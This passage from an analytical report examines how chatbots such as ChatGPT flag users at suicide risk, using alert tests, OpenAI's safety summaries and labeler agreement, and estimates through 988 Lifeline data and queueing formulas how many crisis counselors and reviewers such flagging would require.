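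A larger test examined the alerts that ChatGPT sends to parents. Testers from a branch of Common Sense Media set up more than a dozen new teenage accounts linked to a parent's and wrote explicitly about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating. These accounts triggered no alerts, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026. Only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations triggered any. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports two alerts in total across 450 prompts.

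OpenAI disputed the result. According to Geo News, a spokesperson told Reuters that linking accounts and activating alerts can take hours, so much of the testing may have finished before the alerts were on. Common Sense Media replied that some accounts had been linked long enough and still produced no timely alerts.

The test can't show how good OpenAI's classifiers are. OpenAI's staff review a flagged conversation before they notify a parent, so a parent may get no alert because the software missed the message, because a reviewer decided against sending one or because the link was not yet active. Two alerts in 450 prompts also can't be read as a sensitivity of 0.4%, because one alert can cover a whole conversation. OpenAI could resolve much of the dispute by publishing how often its system fails to send an alert when it should. The Youth AI Safety Institute listed that figure among the things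 the company had not disclosed.

### Danger that no single message shows

If the institute is right that alerts depend on weeks of history, they could miss a teenager who states a plan on the first evening. But a system that scores one message at a time can miss a user whose messages are alarming only when read together, as Adam Raine's lawyers argued about his last weeks.

Suppose Ruth opens a new conversation the next morning and asks how to transfer her car to her sister. Thousands of people ask this for ordinary reasons. Given what she wrote the night before, her question could mean she is putting her affairs in order, but a system that checks only the new conversation can't detect that.

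In May 2026 OpenAI described a feature intended for this problem. A model trained for safety reasoning writes "safety summaries", which are short factual notes about earlier signs of suicide, self-harm or harm to others. ChatGPT can use these notes in later conversations. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when the model should write a note and how long ChatGPT should take it into account.

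OpenAI tested the feature together with new training on conversations designed to be difficult. Safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases improved by 39% when the danger emerged across several conversations, and by 50% when it emerged within one long conversation. These percentages are hard to interpret without the starting points, because a 50% improvement could take a model from 60% safe responses to 90%, or from 30% to 45%. They also describe only ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI has not published how many more people it now flags, or how many of them it flags wrongly.

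The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy in more than 4,000 evaluations. The lower score matters because an error in a note can affect every conversation that ChatGPT interprets using that note, whereas an error in a single message's score affects only that message. If the note about Ruth recorded a line from a story as her own intention, her question about the car would look sinister for no reason.

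Context can also help a system detect danger it would otherwise miss. Stamatis and colleagues describe an Ash user who had set up a private code in which shapes stood for self-harm or suicidal thoughts and colors for how close the danger was. When the user later wrote only in the code, the live classifier did not flag the messages, but the chatbot had the earlier explanation, recognized the meaning and offered crisis resources. Better use of context would therefore raise the number of flags even if no more people were in danger, so a rise in OpenAI's next estimate could reflect either better detection or more people in danger.

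### Who decides that a flag is right

All of these error rates compare the software's decision with the opinion of a person who read the same text. When readers disagree with each other, some of the software's apparent errors may be the readers' mistakes.

OpenAI found that its clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time when judging whether the chatbot's replies were desirable. If each clinician had called half of the replies undesirable at random, they would have agreed 50% of the time. The psychologists who reviewed Ash's conversations agreed on 332 of 343 (97%), and a third psychologist settled the rest. They had a narrower task, which was to decide whether a conversation contained suicidal thoughts or self-injury and whether the user had received crisis resources. Neither group was judging how much danger the user was in.

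When so few users are at risk, even a small rate of error in human labels can badly distort a measurement of software's accuracy. For example, software might flag exactly the 150 people at risk among 100,000 users. If a clinician labels all 100,000, recognizes every real case, and mistakenly labels 1% of the others as at risk, the clinician's list will have about 1,150 people. Measured against that list, the software would appear to have found only 13% of the cases, even though it found all of them.

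Researchers reduce this problem by having several experts label each case. For *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), a psychologist and two counselors or therapists separately rated each of 90 simulated conversations, after training and without knowing which chatbot they were reading. That required 270 ratings, which is one reason such studies stay small. Outsiders can seldom check the labels. For good privacy reasons, Slingshot AI does not release its users' transcripts, and *SuiChat-CN* (2026), a test of how well software judges suicide risk from context in Chinese group chats, restricts its data to accredited research institutions.

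Whether a flag is wrong depends on what it is for, and adding more experts cannot settle that. Anthropic deliberately shows its banner to novelists and to users who want advice on helping someone else in distress. It says on its help page that it would rather offer support to someone who does not need it than miss someone who does. By that standard, a flag on a novelist's death scene is correct, and the novelist can dismiss the banner with one click. If the same flag sent the draft to a human reviewer, it would be a mistake that took up the reviewer's time and exposed private work to a stranger. The same software can therefore have high precision when its flags trigger referrals and low precision when they trigger human review.

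Experts who label conversations also have only the transcripts to go on. They may agree that a message expresses a wish to die without knowing whether the writer means it, and predicting whether that person will later attempt suicide is even harder. Someone who hides suicidal thoughts from the chatbot, as Stacey Freedenthal once hid hers from her parents, leaves nothing to label. Not flagging that person then counts as a correct decision, so the more people hide such thoughts, the more the software's measured sensitivity overstates the share of suicidal people it detects.

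## How many counselors there are, and what the work does to them

In September 2025, people contacted the 988 Lifeline about 157,000 times a week. OpenAI's estimate implies that 1.8 million ChatGPT users a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, more than eleven times that number. The comparison is rough, because the 988 figure is for contacts in the United States and OpenAI's is for people worldwide, but it gives a sense of how small the service is compared with the demand chatbots could send to it.

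### Calls, texts and chats

The 988 figure comes from *Suicide Prevention* (2026), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). The auditors counted 19.1 million contacts from July 2022, when 988 opened, to September 2025. About 68% were calls, 18% texts and 15% chats. Monthly contacts rose by 90% over the period, from 355,000 to 673,000.

| | Calls | Texts | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|
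| Contacts in July 2022 | 245,905 | 33,279 | 75,441 |
| Contacts in September 2025 | 460,264 | 119,747 | 92,936 |
| Answer rate | 83% in the first month, 90% in the last | 82% to 100%, depending on the month | 70% to 99%, depending on the month |
| Average time to answer, by month | 31 to 39 seconds | 44 seconds to more than 12 minutes | 27 seconds to more than 4 minutes |
| Answered by a local center in September 2025 | 83% | 43% | 39% |

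Waits stayed similar from month to month for callers but varied for people who texted or chatted. Text and chat conversations last longer than calls, although some counselors handle two or more at once. Local text and chat services are also newer. Only 18 states and territories offered them in July 2022, compared with 44 in September 2025. Some of those still close them for part of the day, and the national backup centers then have to take over.

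Even where there is a local service, it often doesn't answer. In the median state, local counselors answered about 60% of texts and 55% of chats in September 2025, and the lowest rate was about 6%. Unanswered calls move to a backup center after two minutes, and texts and chats generally move after five. The backup centers work only in English, so people who ask for a counselor in Spanish have no backup and wait until a Spanish-speaking counselor is free or they give up.

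Federal officials told GAO that a surge of texts and chats in June and July 2024 had lowered answer rates and lengthened waits. Answer rates fell again from June to September 2025, when more people texted and conversations grew longer.

These weaknesses matter for chatbot users, who may prefer to keep typing. If Ruth finds the telephone line busy during a surge and switches to text, as OpenAI advises, she may wait ten minutes, compared with the usual half a minute on the telephone.

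### Who gives up, and where

About one call in ten, or roughly 1,500 a day, went unanswered in September 2025. Some callers changed their minds, some lost the connection, and others probably hung up because nobody answered. The data don't show how many calls ended for each reason.

988 Lifeline's *In-State KPI Report June 2026* (2026) covers calls to local centers in 54 states and territories, including the District of Columbia. Its figures add up to 480,868 calls, 4% more than the whole network received in September 2025, even though they leave out the separate Spanish-language service. The local centers answered 86% of the calls, callers abandoned 9%, and 4% (about 20,200) went to the national backup. If the backup centers answered all of those, the overall answer rate would be 91%, about the same as nine months earlier. The network has therefore roughly kept pace with call volume.

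Texas answered 70% of its 28,222 calls, and 19% of its callers hung up before anyone answered. New York received nearly twice as many calls and answered 90%, so call volume alone doesn't explain the difference. Rhode Island answered 99% of its calls, with an average wait of 1.7 seconds.

Texas's average time to answer was 47 seconds, the longest of all. Even that figure makes the service sound better than it was, because it includes only answered calls. A caller who gave up after a minute and a half counts as abandoned and doesn't affect the average. The average wait can therefore be short even when many callers give up, so a company that refers users to 988 should look at both the average wait and the share of calls abandoned.

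The average conversation lasted about 14 minutes when each state is weighted by the number of calls it answered. State averages ranged from 7 minutes in Mississippi to almost 21 in West Virginia. These figures cover talk time, which ends when the call disconnects. Handle time is longer because it also includes the counselor's notes and follow-up.

Shorter conversations would let the same staff answer more people. Texas counselors spent about 5,700 hours talking in June, at 17 minutes a call. If they had kept each call to 12 minutes, those hours would have covered every call the state received. But enforcing that limit would mean cutting off callers like Ruth to make time for other people who need the same help. Rhode Island's calls averaged 16 minutes, so a center with enough staff for its volume can answer quickly without hurrying callers.

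### How the flagged users compare

NPR used an earlier count of 900 million ChatGPT users and calculated 1.35 million people a week. That is still almost nine times 988's weekly contacts, so the choice of user count makes little difference to the comparison, which has more important problems.

The 988 line counts contacts, and the same person may make many of them. Officials in one state told GAO that a few people call hundreds of times a week, often hanging up until they reach the staff member they want. A few frequent callers can greatly change the volume on a small line. The videophone service for deaf and hard-of-hearing people received between 496 and 7,086 calls a month, and officials attributed part of one increase to people who used it heavily. The number of different people who reach 988 each week must therefore be smaller than 157,000, so the true gap is wider.

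Other differences narrow the gap. 988 also serves people with drug or alcohol problems and people in distress who have no thoughts of suicide, whom OpenAI's estimate doesn't cover. Some ChatGPT users who show signs of suicidal intent already call 988. Above all, most of the 1.8 million users probably live outside the United States and could not use 988.

If a tenth of them are American, that is 180,000 people a week. If each of them made one contact, 988's volume would more than double. If only one in ten accepted the offer, the increase would be 18,000 a week, or about 11%. Both the American share and the acceptance rate are assumptions, and the added load depends heavily on the acceptance rate. A chatbot that merely shows a number might add little, while one that is good at persuading people to talk to a counselor could overwhelm 988.

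The network took more than three years to grow from about 80,000 contacts a week to 157,000. To take all 180,000 of those users, it would have to grow by more than twice as much, presumably in much less time.

Unmet need may also exist outside chatbot conversations. In 2024 survey estimates cited by GAO, 14.3 million American adults and 2.6 million adolescents had seriously thought about suicide in the past year. At its September 2025 pace, 988 receives about 8 million contacts a year. Even if each came from a different suicidal person, more than half of the 16.9 million would not have contacted it. Many of them may not want to. But a chatbot that detects suicidal thoughts is likely to find people who have never contacted a crisis line, and the lines have never had to staff for them.

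### How many people do the work

Official figures cover the contacts in much more detail than they cover the counselors. Vibrant Emotional Health, the nonprofit that runs the network for SAMHSA, collects only limited staffing information from the more than 200 independent centers, such as how many counselors have finished their required training.

Local counselors spent about 95,600 hours on the phone with callers in June 2026, so an average of 133 across the country were on a call at any moment. A full-time counselor works about 160 hours a month. If counselors spend half of that time talking to callers and the rest on notes, breaks, training and waiting for calls, the local telephone service needs, at a rough estimate, 1,200 full-time counselors.

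Texts and chats add to this. If each takes half an hour and counselors handle two at a time, each uses 15 minutes of a counselor's time. At September 2025 volumes, all three channels would then need about 1,900 full-time counselors, or about 3,100 if counselors spend only 30% of their hours in conversation. This suggests a workforce equal to a few thousand full-time people, but none of these assumptions comes from 988, and the estimate leaves out managers and calls to the backup and Spanish-language centers.

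The number of individuals is probably larger, because some centers rely on volunteers. A volunteer who works one four-hour shift a week provides a tenth of the hours of a full-time employee, so 1,000 such volunteers would supply the equivalent of 100 full-time counselors. The service would still have to screen, train and supervise all 1,000.

### What keeps the services from growing

GAO interviewed officials from nine states and two territories, chosen for their variety, so their answers show what kinds of problems exist but not how common each is nationally. Officials in five of the 11 said that recruiting and keeping staff was a challenge. They mentioned stress, round-the-clock hours and pay that could not compete with other employers. One group said that rural centers had particular trouble with pay. Another said that many counselors leave and each replacement takes a long time to recruit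 and train.

A chatbot can answer a million more people tonight if its maker has the computing power. A crisis center that wants ten more counselors for the night shift has to find people willing to work at night, train them, and keep them once they know what the job is like. Higher pay would presumably help with recruiting and retention, but it can't do much to shorten the training.

Lack of money is the other common obstacle. Officials in four of the 11 states or territories cited it, and in three of those it had kept, or might keep, centers from hiring enough people. Officials in 10 of the 11 stressed how much local services depended on federal funds. Those in one state expected a loss of federal money to force it to shorten its opening hours and phase out texts and chats, which chatbot users might find easiest to use.

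A funding decision can quickly remove capacity, as happened with the specialized service for LGBTQ+ youth and young adults. It received 1,752 contacts in September 2022, its first month, and 69,571 in June 2025, about 16,000 a week. SAMHSA ended it on July 17, 2025, saying it had spent all the money provided for the service. Congress later restored the funding and directed the agency to use it for LGBTQ+ youth. In March 2026 officials were still working through the requirements.

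That service had struggled to keep up with its growth. Depending on the month, its counselors answered between 62% and 85% of calls and as few as 33% of chats. People they could not answer in time went to other parts of the network. After July 2025, everyone who would have used the service had to contact those other parts first, where they could still reach a counselor but not one from a service set up for them.

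Text and chat results had already worsened in June of that summer, when the specialized service was still open. Officials pointed to rising text volume and longer conversations. The closure may have made results worse from July onward, but the monthly totals can't show whether it did.

Officials in two states told GAO that changes in SAMHSA's workforce had led to fewer meetings with the people who oversaw their programs. By March 2026, SAMHSA said all those oversight positions were filled again.

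Centers can prepare for increases in call volume that they expect. Since December 2023, they have been able to compare their planned staffing with a call forecast that Vibrant generally updates daily. Before 988 started routing calls by location, Vibrant estimated how each state's volume would change and met with officials from those that expected the largest increases.

Chatbot companies could give the same kind of notice. A company that lowers the threshold for showing a helpline may send many more people to it the next morning, and a forecast based on past calls would miss that increase. Advance notice would help centers schedule their existing counselors for the shifts when they are most needed, though it would not add to their number.

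### Training 300 people to stand still

Turnover limits how fast a service can grow, which a headcount doesn't show. For example, a service with 1,000 full-time counselors that lost 30% of them a year would have to train 300 people a year just to stay the same size. If a fifth of trainees dropped out before finishing, it would have to recruit 375.

Training also uses up working time. If a new counselor needs eight weeks before taking contacts alone, the 300 successful trainees spend 2,400 weeks learning, the equivalent of 46 full-time employees for a year. Experienced counselors have to supervise them, which takes more hours away from callers. If people are equally likely to leave at any stage, about a quarter of the counselors at any time have less than a year's experience.

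988's volume has risen by an average of about 22% a year since July 2022. To match that pace without changing each counselor's workload, a service that started the year with 1,000 counselors would need to hire 520 more by the end of it, 300 as replacements and 220 to handle the growth. Doubling the number of counselors in a year would take at least 1,300 hires, or about 1,460 if recruits arrived steadily and left at the same rate as everyone else.

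Retaining counselors therefore adds as much capacity as recruiting them. If the same service cut its losses from 30% to 20%, it would have 100 more trained people at the end of the year from the same intake. The 30% is illustrative, not a measured rate for 988, and the real rate will differ from center to center.

If a chatbot company plans to hire its own counselors, the people who can start soonest are those who already work for crisis lines. When the company hires one away with a better salary, the crisis line has to train a replacement, and the total number of counselors available to help does not rise until that training is finished.

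### What counselors carry home

Researchers use several terms for the effects of this work. Burnout usually refers to exhaustion and detachment from prolonged stress at work. Secondary trauma means symptoms like those of a trauma survivor, such as intrusive images or trouble sleeping, in someone who has only heard or read about the event. A counselor can have either without the other. One who leaves because of the night shifts may be burned out, while one who still thinks about a particular caller months later may have secondary trauma.

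The state officials GAO interviewed said they found it hard to keep staff partly because crisis counseling is stressful and emotionally taxing. They also cited pay and hours, and a counselor may quit for all three reasons. Because these officials see resignations, their account makes a link between distress and turnover plausible, but it doesn't measure how many counselors have symptoms.

Some of the strain comes from people who are not seeking help. Officials in two states mentioned abusive or harassing contacts, which wear down counselors and take up time that someone else may need. A company that connected chatbot users to counselors would also need a way to handle abuse, since some users who abuse the chatbot will do the same to the counselor.

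State officials described several efforts to improve retention. Three states changed how they hire, for instance by giving candidates a clearer idea of the job. Four added training or mentoring, and one of these was preparing courses on burnout and resilience. Three provided break rooms or made sure staff took breaks, and one raised salaries and allowed flexible schedules and work from home. SAMHSA offered webinars on managing stress. The officials didn't give turnover rates from before and after the changes, so it isn't clear which of these efforts work.

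Telling candidates what the work is like should reduce the number who leave in the first months, before the service has recovered the cost of training them. A webinar on stress will probably help less, because it doesn't change the night shifts, the pay or the number of calls.

Protecting counselors also takes time away from callers. If a service with 1,000 full-time counselors gives each of them an hour a week to talk over difficult conversations, it loses the working time of 25 employees. If each replacement takes eight weeks to train, the hour would have to prevent about 160 departures a year to save as much training time as it uses. That would mean cutting turnover from 30% to 14%, which is a lot to expect. But this calculation leaves out the cost of recruiting, the value of experience and the harm to the counselors themselves, any of which may justify the hour.

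### OpenAI's reviewers

The people who review flagged ChatGPT conversations do a different job from counselors, but there are too few of them as well. *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*, a story from the Pulitzer Center, a nonprofit that supports journalism, describes a tiny group that searches through millions of messages and cannot keep up. It begins with a woman called Sarah, who used to feel she read people's diaries for a living.

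OpenAI's August 2025 post partly supports this. OpenAI wrote that "a small team", trained on its usage policies and authorized to ban accounts, reviewed the conversations of users who seemed to be planning to harm others. The post describes the team as a specialized safeguard and does not suggest that it had fallen behind. The post also concerns threats to other people, and OpenAI has since assigned reviewers to handle alerts to trusted contacts as well.

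OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* likewise treats the two dangers differently. The company itself acts against users who plan violence, but when users may harm themselves, it relies mainly on ChatGPT's replies and referrals. The second approach requires much less of a small team, because ChatGPT handles most of the response and users follow up on the referrals themselves.

This division of labor is reasonable if the reviewers see only a small, well-chosen part of the self-harm flags, but it fails if OpenAI depends on them for more. Suppose 50 reviewers each work 40 hours a week and spend five minutes on a conversation. They can read 24,000 conversations a week, enough to read one from just over 1% of the 1.8 million users with signs of suicidal intent. Even if the software sent them only the most serious 30,000, they would fall 6,000 further behind every week. After a month, a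 newly flagged conversation would wait a week unless someone moved it up the queue. The team size and reading time are invented, but any team that receives more than it can read falls further behind each week and eventually reads about emergencies after they are over.

To meet its aim of notifying parents within an hour, OpenAI therefore has to employ more reviewers than the average week requires or stop sending them some of the flags. Without the numbers that Josh Golin asked for, parents can learn little from a promise of full human review.

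*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), which draws on leaked internal documents and real prompts, reports that people also read users' ChatGPT conversations to improve OpenAI's models. Those conversations can include sensitive personal information. These readers shouldn't be counted in estimates of the safety team's size, because their job is to help make the answers better. But they may come across someone like Ruth, and a company that employs them needs to tell them what to do when that happens.

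A user who objects to safety reviewers reading a message about suicide may not know that somebody else could read the same message for product development.

### The workers who labeled the worst text

Before OpenAI could detect dangerous text automatically, people had to read examples of it. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, reported that outsourced workers in Kenya read and labeled some of this text so that the company could make ChatGPT less likely to produce it. OpenAI signed three contracts for the work in late 2021, together worth about $200,000, according to PC Gamer's *To make an AI chat bot behave*. Workers said that the graphic text had left them "mentally scarred".

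An OpenAI spokesperson said that classifying harmful material was a necessary step in keeping violent and sexual content out of the training data and in building tools to detect it. That may be true, but it doesn't answer the complaint about working conditions. People had to read such text to help build the detection tools that now spare some others from reading it.

The workers' accounts show that text alone can distress its readers, even when they have no contact with the writer. The accounts don't show how often this happens, because a journalist looking into bad conditions will speak to people who suffered from them.

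Labelers' experience doesn't transfer directly to crisis counselors. Labelers read one disturbing passage after another and can't help anyone in them. Counselors can respond, and they sometimes hear a caller grow calmer, which may make the work easier to bear. But they are talking to a real person, and may be the last person the caller talks to. OpenAI's reviewers are somewhere between the two. They read about real people and can act on what they read, but they can't ask the user a question and may never learn what happened next.

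Sama, the company that employed the Kenyan workers, said they could see professional therapists at any time, individually or in groups. The workers who spoke to Perrigo said they had been offered only group sessions. Records of how many workers asked for an individual session, and how many got one, would be a much better way to judge such protective measures than an employer's list of benefits.

Some protections that help image moderators are of little use to people who review conversations. An employer can blur a violent picture or show it in gray, and a moderator may still be able to classify it. But a reviewer deciding whether Ruth means what she wrote needs to read her words, including the parts that are hardest to read. The employer can still limit how many such conversations each person reads in a shift, lengthen the breaks between them and make sure someone is there to talk to afterward.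 Each of these measures lowers the number of conversations a person can handle, so the employer has to hire more people for the same number of flags.

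## How many counselors a given volume would need

To work out how many counselors it needs, a crisis service starts with the number of contacts it receives per hour and their average handle time. Multiplying the number of contacts per hour by the handle time in hours gives the offered load, which is the average number of counselors who would be busy if nobody waited or left. For example, twelve contacts an hour at half an hour each give an offered load of six.

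Six counselors could not run that service well. Contacts average one every five minutes but arrive irregularly, so some hours bring eight and others sixteen. Counselors can't save idle time from a quiet hour for a busy one. With exactly six counselors, the queue would in theory keep growing as long as people were willing to wait.

### The chance of waiting

Telephone companies met this problem long before crisis lines did, and the standard formula, Erlang C, carries the name of A. K. Erlang, who worked for the Copenhagen Telephone Company. Gans, Koole and Mandelbaum, whose 2003 review is a standard text on call centers, call it the simplest and most widely used model in the industry. For N counselors and an offered load of R, where N is larger than R, it gives the chance that a new caller has to wait:

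chance of waiting = A ÷ (A + B)

A = (Rᴺ ÷ N!) × N ÷ (N − R)

B = 1 + R + R² ÷ 2! + … + Rᴺ⁻¹ ÷ (N − 1)!

N! means all the whole numbers from 1 to N multiplied together. B adds up the situations in which at least one counselor is free, each weighted by how often it occurs. A does the same for the situations in which everyone is busy. The average wait, counting people who don't wait at all, follows from the result:

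average wait = chance of waiting × handle time ÷ (N − R)

With eight counselors and a load of six, A is about 167 and B about 300, so 36% of callers have to wait. The average wait is 0.36 × 30 minutes ÷ 2, or a little over five minutes. With seven counselors it rises to 18 minutes, with nine it falls to two minutes, and with ten it falls to 46 seconds. Each of the ten counselors is busy only 60% of the time, but that spare capacity is needed to keep the wait this short.

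Most of the extra staff are there to absorb chance variation, and the amount of variation grows more slowly than the load. If nobody ever had to wait, the number of conversations in progress would vary around R with a standard deviation of √R. For a load of six that is about 2.4 people. For a load of 600 it is 24, ten times as many people for a hundred times the work. This leads to the square-root rule:

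counselors needed ≈ R + β√R

The multiplier β sets the quality of service. At β = 1, about 22% of callers to a large service have to wait, and a higher β reduces that share. Erlang described the relationship in 1924 and reported that his company had used such rules since 1913. Halfin and Whitt analyzed it formally in 1981. In tests described by Gans and colleagues, the rule rarely missed the best staffing level by more than one person.

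### 1.8 million contacts a week

Suppose that each of the 1.8 million ChatGPT users a week who may show signs of suicidal intent has one conversation with a counselor, and that each conversation takes 30 minutes of a counselor's time. That averages 10,714 contacts an hour, day and night, which would keep an average of 5,357 counselors busy at once (the offered load).

The square root of 5,357 is 73, so with β = 1 the service needs 73 people on shift beyond those who are busy. The average wait is then between five and six seconds. Answering this quickly takes only 1.4% more staff than the conversations themselves require.

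The conversations take 900,000 hours a week. If each full-time counselor has 25 contact hours a week, the service needs 36,000 counselors, plus about 490 to keep the 73 extra people on shift around the clock. A similar rough calculation put the staff needed for 988's calls, texts and chats at 1,900 to 3,100. Gans and colleagues found that many call centers lose more than half their employees each year. At that rate, a service with 36,000 counselors would have to train more than 18,000 replacements a year.

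At this scale, the obstacle is the amount of work. Shortening the average contact by one minute would reduce the number of counselor jobs needed by 1,200, compared with 490 for a queueing system that needed no buffer.

But counselors may need those minutes. At 113, the Dutch suicide prevention line, telephone calls last about 18 minutes and chats that have passed an initial screening last 34, according to *A Call Center Model for Online Mental Health Support*, by de Boer, Mérelle and colleagues. These figures exclude the time counselors spend filling in a form afterward and recovering from a hard conversation. Staff estimate that recovery takes about two minutes on average. Two minutes for each of 1.8 million contacts would occupy 2,400 full-time counselors.

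The table changes one assumption at a time. It leaves out the buffer, and every row keeps the 25 contact hours.

| Assumption changed | Items per week | Staff time per item | Average number busy | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 million | 30 minutes | 5,357 | 36,000 |
| 5% of users accept a counselor | 90,000 | 30 minutes | 268 | 1,800 |
| Counselors handle two chats at once | 1.8 million | 15 minutes | 2,679 | 18,000 |
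| A three-minute human review replaces counseling | 1.8 million | 3 minutes | 536 | 3,600 |
| False flags added, 99.9% specificity | 2.8 million | 30 minutes | 8,333 | 56,000 |
| False flags added, 99.5% specificity | 7.6 million | 30 minutes | 22,619 | 152,000 |

The acceptance rate makes the largest difference to staffing. If only one user in twenty wants to talk to a person, a service about the size of 988 could handle the volume. That would keep costs low but would not necessarily be good, since the other 1.71 million people would still have only the chatbot.

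The estimate of 18,000 assumes that counselors can handle two chats at once without either chat taking longer. If handling two at once lengthened each chat from 30 minutes to 40, the estimate would be 24,000.

The three-minute review time is a guess. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026), which tested language models on transcripts from one helpline, suggests that an unnecessary review may take a supervisor a few minutes and is far less harmful than missing a caller at high risk. It recommends giving staff an estimate of the extra reviews per week before turning on such a tool. A single helpline may be able to handle these reviews easily, but at 99.5% specificity, ChatGPT's 6 million false flags a week would require 12,000 full-time reviewers.

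The last two rows are pessimistic because they assume that each false flag takes 30 minutes, and a counselor would soon recognize one, such as a novelist working on a novel. If each false flag took five minutes, the total at 99.5% specificity would fall from 152,000 to about 52,000.

A company would probably combine several of these changes, and the order of the steps would then matter. Suppose reviewers spend three minutes reading each of the 7.6 million flagged conversations and recognize every real case, and the chatbot then offers those users a counselor. If 5% accept, the company needs 15,200 reviewers but only about 1,600 counselors. If the chatbot instead makes the offer to everyone it flags, and 5% accept, the company needs 7,600 counselors and no reviewers. It would probably need fewer counselors than that, because people who aren't in danger have less reason to accept. Asking users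 directly would thus take less than half the staff, and nobody would read the conversations of users who declined help. But a user like Ruth who refused the offer would then get no human attention.

An early filter can reduce the number of staff a helpline needs. At 113, the Dutch line, every chat begins with a triage worker, who can handle five at once and spends about 19 minutes on each. During the day, about half of the chats go on to a counselor. The rest end with the triage worker, some because the person has contacted the wrong helpline or is playing a prank. An average chat therefore takes 3.8 minutes of a triage worker's time and 17 minutes of a counselor's. At that rate, 1.8 million chats would need about 25,000 staff. The reduction could be smaller for ChatGPT's flagged users, because triage workers might be able to send away a smaller share of them.

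### When people leave the queue

Erlang C assumes that callers wait forever. The Erlang A model, which Palm introduced, gives each caller a limit, and those who reach it hang up. Mandelbaum and Zeltyn (2005), in *The Palm/Erlang-A Queue, with Applications to Call Centers*, derive a simple relationship from it:

share who leave = average wait ÷ average patience

In one of their examples, 50 agents take 48 one-minute calls a minute, and callers' patience, the time they would wait before leaving, averages two minutes. About 3.1% of callers leave, and the average wait, including those who leave, is 3.7 seconds. Erlang C predicts 20.8 seconds for the same center. The wait is shorter in their example because each person who leaves shortens the queue for everyone behind, and people leave mostly when the queue is long.

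A bank may be content with this. In another of their examples, a center with no buffer answers half of its callers immediately and loses only 2%, which they call remarkable performance. But someone who hangs up on a crisis line may be in danger. If the service for 1.8 million users had no buffer and people waited four minutes on average before leaving, about 14,000 a week would leave. With the 73 extra people on shift, about 4,000 would. Because the buffer is a small part of the staff and would keep about 10,000 people a week from leaving, it would be a poor place to economize.

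In the model of the Dutch line, de Boer and colleagues assumed that callers would wait four minutes and people using chat would wait ten. They relied on estimates from staff because too few callers went unanswered to measure patience well. Nobody knows how long a chatbot user would wait for a counselor. Someone used to replies within seconds might leave sooner, or might stay longer if the chatbot kept talking in the meantime.

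When contacts arrive faster than counselors can handle them, a buffer no longer helps. Whitt (2004), in *Efficiency-Driven Heavy-Traffic Approximations for Many-Server Queues with Abandonments*, showed that in a large service the share who leave then approaches

(arrivals − capacity) ÷ arrivals

In one of his examples, 100 agents can handle 20 calls a minute and 22 arrive. The formula gives 9.1% as the share of callers who leave, and the exact figure is 9.9%. The formula is less accurate when the overload is slight, because chance variation still matters. At 20.4 calls a minute, it gives 2%, but the exact figure is 5%.

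The share of callers who leave an overloaded line doesn't depend on how patient they are. If callers are willing to wait twice as long, they wait twice as long and the same share leaves, because the counselors can't answer any more of them. Soothing music and apologies would therefore not reduce that share.

As in Texas, a short average wait can hide many abandoned calls. Suppose the company hires 18,000 counselors instead of 36,000, so that twice as many contacts arrive as they can handle. Half of the people, 900,000 a week, leave before anyone answers. If people are willing to wait one minute on average, the formula gives an average wait of only 30 seconds, including those who leave. For those who are answered, Whitt's approximation of the average wait is average patience multiplied by the natural logarithm of the ratio of arrivals to capacity, which comes to 42 seconds. The company could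 truthfully report an average answer time of 42 seconds, only slightly slower than 988's telephone service, while losing half of the people who asked for help.

In this model, the average wait can never exceed callers' average patience, however bad the shortage becomes. A manager judged only on the waits of callers who got through would have an incentive to answer the newest caller first. Mandelbaum and Zeltyn point out that this order gives the best possible score on that measure, at the expense of those who have waited longest. If a center could report only one number, Mandelbaum and Zeltyn would choose the share of callers who leave before being answered.

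Some people who hang up will try again. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a study of access to SNAP, the American food assistance program, found that Erlang A recommends too few staff when this happens because it assumes that nobody who hangs up calls back. For example, if 1,200 people an hour call a service that can answer 1,000, Erlang A predicts that about 17% of calls will fail. If half of the failed calls are followed by another attempt, the service receives 1,400 calls an hour and 29% of them fail, although the number of people who never get through is still 200. The number of calls therefore overstates how many people are calling, and someone in crisis may give up after any failed attempt.

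### Nights and surges

The 10,714 contacts an hour is an average over the whole week. If the company had 5,357 counselors on shift at all times and arrivals rose 30% above average for four hours each evening, about 23% of the people who came in those hours, or nearly 13,000 every evening, would leave without reaching a counselor. Early in the morning, many counselors would have nobody to talk to.

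Scheduling can reduce the mismatch but not remove it, since few people will come to work for a four-hour peak. Peak times also differ by channel. At 113, most telephone calls arrive between noon and 8 p.m., while chats peak at about 8 p.m. A chatbot company that recruited counselors for office hours would therefore miss many of the people it wanted to reach.

China's national hotline, 12356, shows that many calls can go unassessed when staffing doesn't follow demand. Zhang and Ouyang (2026), in *Mental Health Support Hotlines as Capacity-Limited Services*, analyzed 68,371 attempts to call one of its sites between June and November 2025 and found that 78.7% never reached an operator's assessment. The figure was 54% during the day and almost 92% in the evening and overnight.

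Assessed calls at that site lasted an average of 24.1 minutes. If every attempt had been answered and had lasted that long, the calls would have occupied an average of about 11 operators in the evening, six in the daytime and four overnight (the offered load). The site assessed only about 8% of evening attempts, and those calls occupied about one operator on average. The offered load assumes that each attempt came from a different person. Callers are anonymous, and some probably tried repeatedly, so answering more of them would also reduce the number of attempts.

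Zhang and Ouyang estimate that about 16% of unassessed call attempts overnight, when volume was lowest, involved suicidal thoughts, compared with 8% in the daytime. Nobody recorded what these callers wanted to say, so the estimate assumes they resembled the callers whom operators assessed at the same time of day. If the estimate is right, a service that staffed by volume alone would have the fewest people on shift when each missed call was most likely to be serious.

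Improving the evening service would not take many people. Assessing evening callers at the typical daytime rate of 48% would add about 77 assessments and 31 hours of work a day. Seven of those assessments would involve suicidal thoughts. At 25 contact hours per operator per week, the added work would require about nine full-time operators.

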